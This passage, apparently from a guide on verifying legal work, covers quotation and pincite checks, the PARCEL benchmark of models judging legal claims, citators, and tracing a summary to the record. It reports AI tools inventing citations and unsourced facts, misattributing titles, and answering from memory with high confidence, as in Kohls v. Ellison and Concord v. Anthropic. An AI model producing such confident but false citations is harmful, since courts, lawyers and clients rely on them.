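Once a lookup confirms that a case exists, someone has to open it and compare it with the brief. The reader looks for the quoted words, checks that they are on the cited page and in the court's own opinion, and works out whether the court decided the point and whether the brief states it fairly. Finally, the reader uses a citator to see how later courts have treated the decision. Software can check a quotation almost unaided, but the later steps need more legal judgment.

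### Quotations and page numbers

A program can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the same words. It has to allow for changes lawyers may properly make, such as a bracketed capital in "[T]he parties' dispute" or an ellipsis in place of a few words. It can ignore the brackets, split the quotation at the ellipsis and look for each piece in order. If the brief omits words, a person should still read the whole sentence in the opinion, because the missing words may include "not" or "unless".

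An exact search is better for checking quotations than a language model, which may accept a paraphrase as a quotation. In one of their altered excerpts, Liu and colleagues changed a quotation about a dispute from "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning is the same, so the error can be found only by comparing the wording.

Even when a quotation matches the cited opinion, that opinion may be quoting another. The phrase "an abuse of the adversary system", quoted earlier from *Noland*, originally comes from *Mata*, so a careful brief would add "(quoting *Mata*)". The difference can matter because a published decision of California's Court of Appeal, like *Noland*, binds the state's trial courts, while a ruling by a single federal trial judge, like Castel's in *Mata*, binds no other court.

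To check the pincite, the reader opens the cited page and reads a little before and after it, since the passage may run across pages. Most of the AI agents in LePhantomCite missed wrong pincites more often than any other error, so this is a poor check to leave to software unless the text has reliable page markers.

### Whether the court decided the point

An appeal court's decision can contain several opinions. The majority opinion gives the court's ruling, a concurrence reaches the same result for other reasons, and a dissent explains why a judge would have decided differently. Databases may keep them together in one text, so a search for a quoted sentence can find it in the dissent. Even the majority opinion contains statements the court does not adopt, because judges summarise the losing side's argument before rejecting it.

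The reader then has to separate the holding, the court's ruling on a point it had to decide, from dicta, its passing remarks. Only a holding binds lower courts. In *Mata*, Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. This is probably a dictum, because he was deciding whether to punish lawyers who had stood by invented cases and did not have to rule on AI research in general. A lawyer may quote the sentence but shouldn't write that *Mata* "held" it.

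Lawyers often state what a case decided in an explanatory parenthetical, a short note after the citation that begins with a word such as "holding" or "noting". The reader can check whether that word accurately describes what the court did. Lawyers can still disagree in good faith about the answer, because the scope of a holding depends on which facts mattered to the result, and courts don't always say which ones did.

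In another LePhantomCite excerpt, the original brief stated that certain rules "cannot support a claim for retaliatory discharge", meaning a claim that an employer dismissed someone as a punishment. The altered version extended this to any private policies under Kansas law. The broader version goes too far if the result depended on what those particular rules provided, but a lawyer could defend it if the court's reasoning applied to private policies generally. Choosing between these readings requires knowing the court's reasoning and often the earlier cases behind it, which can't be learned by comparing two sentences.

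### PARCEL: a test of the comparison

A cited opinion can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests how well language models tell these three apart. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

The researchers first collected explanatory parentheticals from 85 real briefs and kept 180 as examples of style. A language model then read 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 and wrote 849 claims that the decisions support, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The model then wrote two kinds of false versions of these claims, with the full decision available to it.

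A Refuted claim contradicts the decision. The model wrote these claims by swapping one person or statute for another in the same opinion, reversing the outcome, changing a condition (such as from "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of"), or attributing the majority's holding to the dissent or the reverse. A Not Found claim has no basis in the decision. It may mention a precedent the decision never cites, report that the court declined to address an argument the decision never discusses, or add a plausible detail such as the length of a defendant's sentence.

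The finished set has 3,396 claims, of which a quarter are Supported, half Refuted and a quarter Not Found. Seven models each received the full decision with one claim at a time and chose a label.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a checker does the most harm when it passes a false claim. Demir and Canbaz therefore also measured the false entailment rate, the share of false claims that a model marks as Supported:

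FER = P(predicted Supported | truly Refuted or Not Found).

| Model | Accuracy | FER, all false claims | FER, Refuted only | FER, Not Found only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.47% | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.36% | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 3.97% | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 6.17% | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 8.96% | 6.73% | 13.43% |
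| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.98% | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.21% | 4.42% | 48.76% |

Although Llama was 81% accurate, it passed almost half of the Not Found claims. Overall, the seven models passed 15.4% of Not Found claims as Supported, compared with 4.3% of Refuted ones. This is probably because a model can recognise a contradiction from a single passage, but has to consider the whole opinion to conclude that something is missing.

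The overall rate depends on the mix of claims. PARCEL has two Refuted claims for every Not Found claim, so GLM-4.7's rate is (2 × 1.18 + 9.55) / 3, or 3.97%. In *Blackwell v. Eskin*, the Pennsylvania example described earlier, the opinion did not address the point. If most real misrepresentations are of that kind, the last column is a better estimate of the rate a court would see.

Among the Refuted claims, models did best on altered conditions (97% correct on average) and worst on swaps between majority and dissent (86%). The hardest claims overall mentioned a precedent that the decision never cites. The models classified only 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. But a text search for the precedent's name would expose such a claim at once, so a checker should run that search before using a model.

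PARCEL is easier than checking a real brief in one important respect, because each model receives the right decision in full and can't fail by retrieving the wrong case or only part of the right one. The claims are also synthetic, and Demir and Canbaz describe no review of the labels by lawyers. The only model they name in describing how they built the set is Gemini 3 Flash, which also came first in the test. Its lead may therefore be partly due to claims written in its own style.

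### The "leaving the scene" example

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One claim describes an "appeal from a criminal conviction involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision is a short order upholding the conviction, which mentions a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a) but does not describe the offence.

The description is accurate, because that section makes it a crime to leave the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. A model that learned this in training can match the section number to the description and mark the claim as Supported. But the task was to judge the claim against the decision alone, so the correct label is Not Found. Demir and Canbaz describe this error as pre-trained legal knowledge overriding the text.

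The model's conclusion is true, and most lawyers would probably accept the parenthetical. Some would call the label pedantic. But the user can't check how the model reached that conclusion, and the same method can produce a false one. If the legislature had renumbered or amended the section, a model might supply the old meaning without any sign of the change. The Thai social security case described earlier shows how much the version of a statute can matter. A better checker would report that the decision gives only the section number, fetch the version of the statute in force at the time, and show the reader both texts.

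Models can recall a good deal of case law from memory. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir showed models only a case's citation and asked them to choose its holding from five options. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models don't depend heavily on this recall when they have a passage to read, since replacing every case name and citation with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. The danger of a model answering from memory is greatest when the passage doesn't address the question.

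### When the right authority is missing

Real research often turns up no suitable case, and a good system should then report that it found none. In Demir's main test, described earlier, six ordinary language models often picked a wrong holding instead.

In one test question, a court refuses to devise a new remedy for an appellant on grounds of fairness and cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeal decision from 2000. When the true holding was removed from the answer choices, all six models chose a statement from another case about remedies that a party had not pursued in time. Both the statement and the passage concern remedies. Verma found a related weakness when he replaced a correct citation with a second case that had criticised the first or distinguished it (explained why it does not apply to different facts). The wrong case can look correct because both cases discuss the same issue.

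Demir also tested four "decision models", language models that return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, so a user can set the confidence level below which the system should stop and ask for help. Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, was the most cautious. It picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions that had no right answer, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ordinary models. But Jev also declined to answer 26.2% of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with 4.2% for Gemini. The other decision models picked a wrong holding in 41% to 61% of the questions that had no right answer, so the format alone does not make a model cautious.

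Asking an ordinary model how sure it is is of limited help. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave its wrong answers an average confidence of 91 out of 100. Demir could reduce errors by rejecting answers below a high confidence threshold, but finding that threshold requires questions with known answers.

Demir's test covers only one kind of absence. It does not cover situations where a researcher finds a case that a later court has overruled, or one from the wrong state.

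### Combining several checkers

The seven models tended to fail on different claims, so all seven failed on only 8 of PARCEL's 3,396 claims (0.24%). GLM-4.7 caught 98% of the swaps between majority and dissent but only 73% of the uncited precedents. Gemini 3 Flash caught 86% of the swaps and 95% of the precedents. Demir and Canbaz conclude that combining models, for instance by majority vote, could substantially reduce the risk.

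Their figures don't support using a simple majority vote, because weaker models can outvote the best one. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims (4.65%), so a majority for the right answer was impossible on those claims. Gemini 3 Flash alone was wrong on only about 3%.

A stricter rule would accept a claim only when all seven models mark it as Supported. At most 8 of the 2,547 false claims (about 0.3%) could then get through. But Llama alone rejected 11% of the supported claims, so the rule would send at least that share of them to a person unnecessarily. It would also require seven model calls per claim.

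Even the eight shared failures are far more than chance would produce. If the models' errors were independent, the probability that all seven fail on the same claim would be the product of their error rates:

0.03 × 0.05 × 0.06 × 0.07 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.19 ≈ 0.000000012.

Over 3,396 claims, that gives about 0.00004 expected failures. Some claims are harder than others, and developers train their models on much of the same text, so a claim that resembles familiar law can mislead all the models. A few of the eight may also have doubtful labels, in which case the models' agreement is a reason to question the label. Another similar model is therefore likely to help less than a text search or a citator, which fail for different reasons.

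Demir tested a system that accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same option. It sent all other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding had been available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct answers hardly changed.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Demir scores each system by

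cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that would do as much harm as one wrong citation. With *k* = 1, Gemini alone scores 21.4 and the pair 22.1, so there is little between them. With *k* = 5, the scores are 95.0 and 59.7. The pair comes out ahead once *k* exceeds about 1.1. Demir knows of no measured value for *k*, but most lawyers would surely put it well above that.

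Demir removed the right authority from 31% of the questions in this test. If it is missing less often in ordinary research, the benefit there would be smaller. When Gemini chose a wrong holding, pplx-decider also chose it about half the time, and a reviewer who sees the two systems agree may check the holding less carefully.

### Whether the authority still stands

The last step is to look the case up in a citator. The main American services are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law. Their editors read later decisions and label how each one treats the earlier case, and the services turn the labels into coloured flags.

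A flag is a reason to read the later decision, because the treatments differ greatly in effect. Overruling a case ends its authority on the overruled point, while distinguishing it leaves the rule intact. A court may also overrule only part of a decision, so the reader has to check whether the brief relies on that part.

A ruling can undermine a decision without mentioning it. Suppose a 2010 decision rests on a rule from a 1990 case, and in 2020 a higher court overrules the 1990 case without mentioning the 2010 decision. No court has criticised the 2010 decision, but the case it relied on is no longer good law. LexisNexis (2025) describes an "At Risk" signal for this situation, which its AI assistant Protégé now displays beside the affected case.

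Citators make mistakes too. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, examined 357 relationships between cases that at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite had labelled as negative. According to Kristina Niedringhaus's 2019 review on Jotwell, only 53 had a negative label from all three services. Some of the disagreement came from false warnings, but when Hellyer read the opinions, he found that Shepard's and KeyCite had missed or mislabelled about a third of the truly negative relationships, and BCite over two-thirds. His sample included four cases that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Each service gave at least one of the four a milder label than "overruled", and one service did so for three.

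Hellyer published in 2018, and the services may have improved since. The newer evidence is thin. NJLLA's *Three citators* reports a small test for New Jersey law librarians, using 30 cases that later courts had disapproved at least in part, found by searching Westlaw for the phrase "we disapprove". Shepard's flagged 29 of them. These are easy cases, since the later court stated its disapproval explicitly. In June 2026, LexisNexis compared its own service with KeyCite on 1,000 cases and reported that the two identify cases that are no longer good law at similar rates. The company has an interest in the comparison, though this finding doesn't favour its product. Shepard's put some signal on 98.7% of the cases, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag, largely because Shepard's also marks positive treatment and other analysis. A missing flag therefore means different things in the two services.

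Citators disagree partly because lawyers themselves disagree. Free Law Project is building a free citator and, according to *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025), has recruited some thirty legal experts to label how cases treat one another. At least two experts read each case, and a third resolves any disagreement. The project still needed an "Ambiguous" category for citations its experts could not agree on. It also has an "Unverifiable" category for predictions by its AI model that lack solid evidence.

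### Using AI to read the later history

The free citator will depend on language models, because Free Law Project can't afford the editors that commercial publishers employ. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes an early trial in which models had to recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The software gave the model the six sentences before and after each mention of the earlier case, labelled as part of a majority, concurring or dissenting opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to find over 90% of the overrulings, but at least one in five of its warnings was false. About 15% of the opinions in the trial had been overruled. The proportion is probably far lower among the cases a checker would meet in practice, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

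A model can get an opinion wrong even when it has the full text. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overrules the earlier one. They gave models the full later decision and asked which case it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-5 71.2%. Some answers listed only one of several overruled cases, some named a case that the court had merely mentioned, and some named a case that was not in the text. GPT-5 was right 82.5% of the time for decisions since 1954 but 35.3% for those before 1882, although the earliest group has only 17 pairs.

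The researchers then gave the models the names of both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. An answer of "unknown" is much safer for a lawyer than a wrong "no", because it prompts a further check.

Classifications of milder treatment are harder to score because several labels may be acceptable. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's data but dropped the relationships he had marked as ambiguous. Of the 239 for which they could obtain the full text, 46 still had more than one acceptable label. They gave models the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label 79.1% of the time with five broad categories, and GPT-5-mini did so 67.7% of the time with the detailed categories.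 Gemini also missed about 9 of the 30 relationships in which the earlier case had lost its authority. Those are the most important to catch, while confusing "criticized" with "questioned" may do little harm in practice.

All these models have successors, so current systems may do better. But *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) still describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved research problem. It presents a search tool for defence lawyers. The tool searches past briefs and internal guidance, including alerts about overturned cases, instead of all case law, partly because of an earlier estimate that appeal courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

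An alternative is to let the model consult an existing citator. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a test of this on documents whose publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. With the correct record, four models identified outdated citations almost as well as a direct lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries, the models caught markedly fewer outdated citations for those documents than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. This happened even when the record stated, truthfully, only that no replacement was recorded.

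Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete brought three of the four models most of the way back to their earlier results, including their earlier false alarms. The fourth recovered only partly. Hellyer found gaps in commercial citators, so a checker that passes citator results to a model should include such a label and report an unflagged case as "no negative treatment found" instead of "good law".

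## Checking facts, case records and data sources

A legal argument can fail because a fact in it is false, even if every case it cites is real, relevant and still good law. Suppose a lawyer cites sound authority that a company is liable for an accident if a supervisor knew of a defect and did nothing, and claims that this supervisor knew. If the supervisor didn't know, the rule doesn't support the lawyer's argument. A citator wouldn't reveal the error, because the fact comes from the record, meaning the testimony, exhibits and other material the parties have put before the court.

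LePhantomCite and PARCEL test statements about case law, so their error rates may not hold for statements about witnesses and exhibits.

### Tracing one sentence to the record

Take an invented case about a forklift accident in a warehouse on 4 March. The file holds 10,000 documents, and the injured driver's lawyer has an AI tool summarise them. The summary contains this sentence:

> The supervisor, Ortiz, knew by 3 March that the brakes were failing (Ortiz Dep. 47:12–18).

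"Dep." stands for deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial, and the numbers refer to page 47, lines 12 to 18, of the transcript. A reviewer opens the transcript and checks each part of the sentence against it: who knew, what he knew and when.

On page 47, Ortiz testifies that he heard about a brake problem at some point in March. This supports the claim that he knew, but not the date. Searching the file for "3 March" leads to Exhibit 14, a maintenance log in which a mechanic recorded worn brakes that day. The log doesn't show that the mechanic told Ortiz. The tool has combined a date from one document with a statement from another, and neither shows that Ortiz knew before the accident.

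The reviewer also has to read beyond the cited lines, because Ortiz may correct himself sixty pages later. Federal rules let a witness who has asked to review the transcript change his answers afterwards, and the tool may never have received the sheet listing the changes.

Some statements in a summary have no source. The tool might add that Ortiz told the driver to keep working, although no witness or document mentions this. The reviewer will notice if the sentence has no reference, but if the model has attached a plausible one, the reviewer has to search the whole file to confirm that nothing supports the statement. PARCEL suggests that software will be weak at catching such statements, since its models passed unsupported claims much more often than contradicted ones.

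A reference can also lead to the wrong source, such as testimony about a different forklift. This is an easy mistake to make with transcripts because they contain the lawyers' questions as well as the answers. A lawyer may ask Ortiz whether he knew about the brakes on 3 March, and Ortiz may answer no. A text search will still find the words in the question, which is not evidence, much as a search of an opinion can find a sentence in the dissent.

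Finally, the tool may leave out a relevant document. Suppose the mechanic emailed Ortiz on the evening of 3 March to say he had replaced the brakes. A summary that omitted this email could mislead the lawyer about the case even if every sentence in it were accurate.

### Why checking the cited pages does not reveal omissions

If the summary cites 40 of the 10,000 documents, a reviewer who opens only those 40 will not see an email that the summary left out. The check would give the same result whether or not the email existed, so it provides no evidence about omissions. To find omissions, the reviewer has to look at at least some of the other 9,960 documents.

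The reviewer can start by comparing the number of documents in the file with the number the tool could read. Scans without readable text, attachments, recordings and documents that arrived late may be missing from its index. The reviewer can then search for evidence that contradicts the summary, for example every message between Ortiz and the mechanic in early March, or every document with the words "brakes" and "replaced".

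A random sample of the uncited documents is less useful than it sounds. If 20 of them matter, or about 0.2%, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

Even if the reviewer finds nothing important in the 300 sampled documents, up to about 1% of the documents, or roughly 100, could still be important (at 95% confidence). Sampling can therefore reveal that a tool misses many important documents, but it is unlikely to find a single decisive email.

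The opposing side often has the strongest reason to look for what is missing. Federal Rule of Evidence 1006 helps because a party who offers a summary of voluminous records as evidence must make the originals available to the other parties. The rule does not apply to a summary that a lawyer uses only to prepare a brief.

### What a reviewer needs, and what logs prove

To repeat this exercise, a reviewer needs the documents and enough information about the tool to know what it could have found.

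| Material | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | Whether a passage supports the sentence | Whether the file is complete |
| Links to page and line | Where the support should be | Whether other passages contradict it |
| Tool, model version and settings | Which system wrote the text | Whether a second run would give the same text |
| Prompts | What the user asked for, including any one-sided request | How the model interpreted it |
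| List of retrieved documents | What the search fetched | Which passages affected the answer |
| Date and coverage of the database | What the tool could have found | Whether it searched well |

The prompts can help explain why the email is missing. If the lawyer asked only for evidence that Ortiz knew about the brakes, the tool may have left the email out because of that request rather than because of a fault.

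A complete and unaltered log can show why the email is missing from the summary. If the log does not list the email among the retrieved documents, the search missed it, and the remedy is a better search or index. If the log does list it, the model had the email and left it out, and the remedy is a different prompt or model, or having a person read the retrieved documents.

The log does not show why the model wrote "by 3 March". An ordinary log does not record how much the prompt, the retrieved passages and the model's training each contributed, and asking the model only produces more generated text. The reviewer could remove Exhibit 14 and run the request several times. If the date disappears from the answers, it probably came from the exhibit. But this test requires the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

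A log may record that someone opened page 47, but not whether that person read it or compared it with the summary.

### Confidentiality and privilege

A lawyer can't always hand materials such as prompts and retrieved documents to the other side. Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and American courts separately protect work that lawyers prepare for litigation. A prompt such as "find the weakest points in Ortiz's testimony" may reveal the lawyer's strategy. The retrieved documents may include medical records, trade secrets or advice to the client.

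The rules are less clear for experts who use AI. Federal civil rules generally require experts hired to testify to disclose the facts or data they considered, but protect draft reports and most communications with the hiring party's lawyer. An expert's conversation with a chatbot could contain both data and drafts. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) notes that only a handful of courts have decided which parts of an expert's prompts and other AI work can enter the record.

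According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), many of the most capable forensic analysis tools are proprietary, and their makers are reluctant to reveal methods that took years to develop.

An opponent can check most factual statements without seeing the lawyer's AI prompts. If the lawyer cites page 47 of a transcript for a date that isn't there, an opponent with the transcript can see the error. Prompts and logs matter more when the parties dispute how a system reached a result that no document contains, or whether someone searched fairly. In those cases, a judge can review the sensitive parts privately or limit who sees them.

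### *Kohls v. Ellison*: an expert with sources that did not exist

Courts rely on experts for facts that judges and jurors can't assess alone, and experts cite academic sources to support them. Case-law databases are little help in checking these sources, so the reviewer has to find each article on the journal's site or in a library database, check its title and authors against the citation, and read it.

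In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs asked a federal court to stop Minnesota from enforcing a law against certain political deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio or video made with AI. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies communication and technology. The plaintiffs alleged that the declaration contained fabricated material. When Ellison's office contacted Hancock, he admitted that he had cited two nonexistent articles and given the wrong authors for a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and hadn't checked the citations it supplied.

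Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025. Hancock stood by the substance of what he had written, and in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, she accepted that he had not meant to cite false sources. She still found that the citations "shatter[ed] his credibility", because he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury. It troubled her that he normally checks citations with reference software for academic articles but had not done so for the court.

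Provinzino assessed the expert's competence, personal knowledge and credibility rather than applying the full test for expert evidence, because courts use less formal standards when deciding whether to block a law temporarily. She declined to consider a corrected declaration from Hancock but admitted the declaration from the state's other expert. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results.

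A federal court in Washington State went further in 2026, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026). It excluded an expert's report under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the ordinary rule on expert testimony, and borrowed Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. The plaintiff's lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the false citations. Asking only the expert might not have revealed this.

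### *Concord v. Anthropic*: a real article under a false name

The source was real in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its use of song lyrics. The parties disagreed about how many records of Claude's prompts and outputs Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist, submitted a declaration on how large the sample had to be.

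Chen proposed a relative margin of error of 25%, so a true rate of 4 in 10,000 could come out as anything from 3 to 5. The choice of margin matters a great deal when an event is rare. If *p* is the event's true rate and ε the relative margin, the sample needed for 95% confidence is about

*n* = 1.96²(1 − *p*) / (ε²*p*).

For an event that occurs once in 10,000 records, a margin of 25% requires about 615,000 records, and a margin of 10% requires about 3.8 million.

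Chen cited an article in *The American Statistician* in support. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces her footnote, which gives the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and the authors as Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. But its link led to "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

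In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's firm, Latham & Watkins, explained the error to the court. She said that a colleague found the real article through Google, and that she then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Her team opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed the wrong title and authors. They also missed two smaller wording errors that Claude had introduced in other citations.

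The article does support Chen. It recommends a relative margin between 10% and 50% for rare events, and 25% falls within that range. Dukanovic's team had therefore completed the harder check and missed an error they could have found by comparing the footnote with the article's first page. They had also used AI after the research was finished, for what looked like a harmless clerical task.

Dukanovic called this an honest mistake, not a fabrication. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) rejected this as an attempt to downplay false information in a sworn declaration. Naboulsi's distinction, described earlier, doesn't resolve the dispute, because the link identifies the intended article but the title and authors don't match it.

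On 23 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph containing the citation. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025) reports that she found it unclear how a manual check could have missed the error and thought the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records. The publishers had asked for 25 million and Anthropic had offered 1 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

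Van Keulen removed one paragraph, while Provinzino excluded an entire declaration. This may be partly because the article existed, but two rulings by different judges at different stages of a case are too few to establish a rule.

### Proposed Rule 707

A lawyer could question Hancock and Chen about their methods. But a party may also offer AI output without an expert, for example through an employee who ran a facial recognition program and does not know how it works. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but it does not clearly apply to that employee. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would impose the same requirements on AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

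The rule is not in force. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules released it for public comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to advance it, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the rule survives, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years from taking effect.

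Supporters of proposed Rule 707 argue that a party can currently avoid Rule 702 by leaving out the expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage the practice, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

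The Justice Department opposed the rule, considering Rule 702 sufficient and the need for a new rule speculative (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Other critics objected to the wording. The original draft covered "machine-generated" evidence, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out could include a computer printout. The American Association for Justice feared that it would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Williams's article also raises the concern that the cost of technical experts would favour richer parties.

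The revised draft answers some of these objections. It covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. But the draft defines AI broadly enough to include many ordinary programs that make predictions. Baker Botts reports that the October panellists still struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. Requiring an expert may also worsen the cost problem.

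The draft note accompanying the rule is useful even without the rule. It lists what a judge would usually consider, including whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert describes the training and tests show a low error rate.

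Rule 707 would not have governed Hancock's or Chen's declaration, because both had a human expert. It also would not cover the forklift summary if the lawyer used it only to write a brief, because a brief is argument, not evidence.

### Questions for judges

State judges already have practical guidance in the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*. It separates "acknowledged" AI evidence, which a party openly presents as such, from "unacknowledged" evidence, which someone may have altered to mislead. Its bench cards (short guides for use in court) list questions for judges to ask about an item's source, its chain of custody (the history of who held it), its metadata (information stored with a file, such as when and on what device it was created) and how it has been verified.

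For a video of the forklift accident, a judge might ask which camera recorded it, who copied the file, whether the timestamp matches the time of the accident, and whether anyone has compared the copy with the original. The centre also advises judges to weigh the value of AI evidence against the risk that it will unfairly influence a jury, and to consider appointing a neutral expert in difficult cases.

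Tracing a statement to an exhibit does not prove that the exhibit is genuine, and software may not be much help in detecting fakes. At the October meeting, OpenAI policy adviser Shira Anderson said she did not expect there to be a scientific way to detect AI-generated images in future, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. In a federal survey, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. This suggests that such disputes are still rare, but the figure can't include fakes that nobody challenged.

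The federal committee has drafted a separate rule for these disputes, Rule 901(c), and is holding it in reserve. A party who calls a video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than courts ordinarily apply to authenticity.

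## What lawyers and litigants must verify

In American courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for these checks, even if an associate, a client or a chatbot wrote the draft.

### What a signature certifies

In federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By presenting a paper to the court, a lawyer or self-represented party certifies that existing law supports the paper's legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The signer is therefore vouching for a reasonable effort to avoid mistakes, and doesn't guarantee that the filing has none.

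Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry into a citation but doesn't explain what that involves. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, set a minimum in *Park v. Kim* (2024), after a lawyer cited a non-existent case from an AI tool. Lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on, a requirement Judge Katherine Polk Failla quotes in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). A fake opinion is not existing law, so an argument can't rest on one. The Second Circuit referred the lawyer to its grievance panel, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) later noted.

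Requiring lawyers to read an authority is stricter than requiring them to look it up, but it is unclear how much of an opinion they must read. A lawyer who reads only the paragraph an AI tool highlighted can confirm a quotation and still miss that it comes from the dissent.

The High Court of England and Wales took much the same position in June 2025 in *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, which it decided together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute with a London council. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. It referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that false citations can lead to contempt proceedings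 and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*: from suspicion to sanction

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement in a federal court in New York. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another seller that wanted the suit dismissed, found that at least thirteen of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

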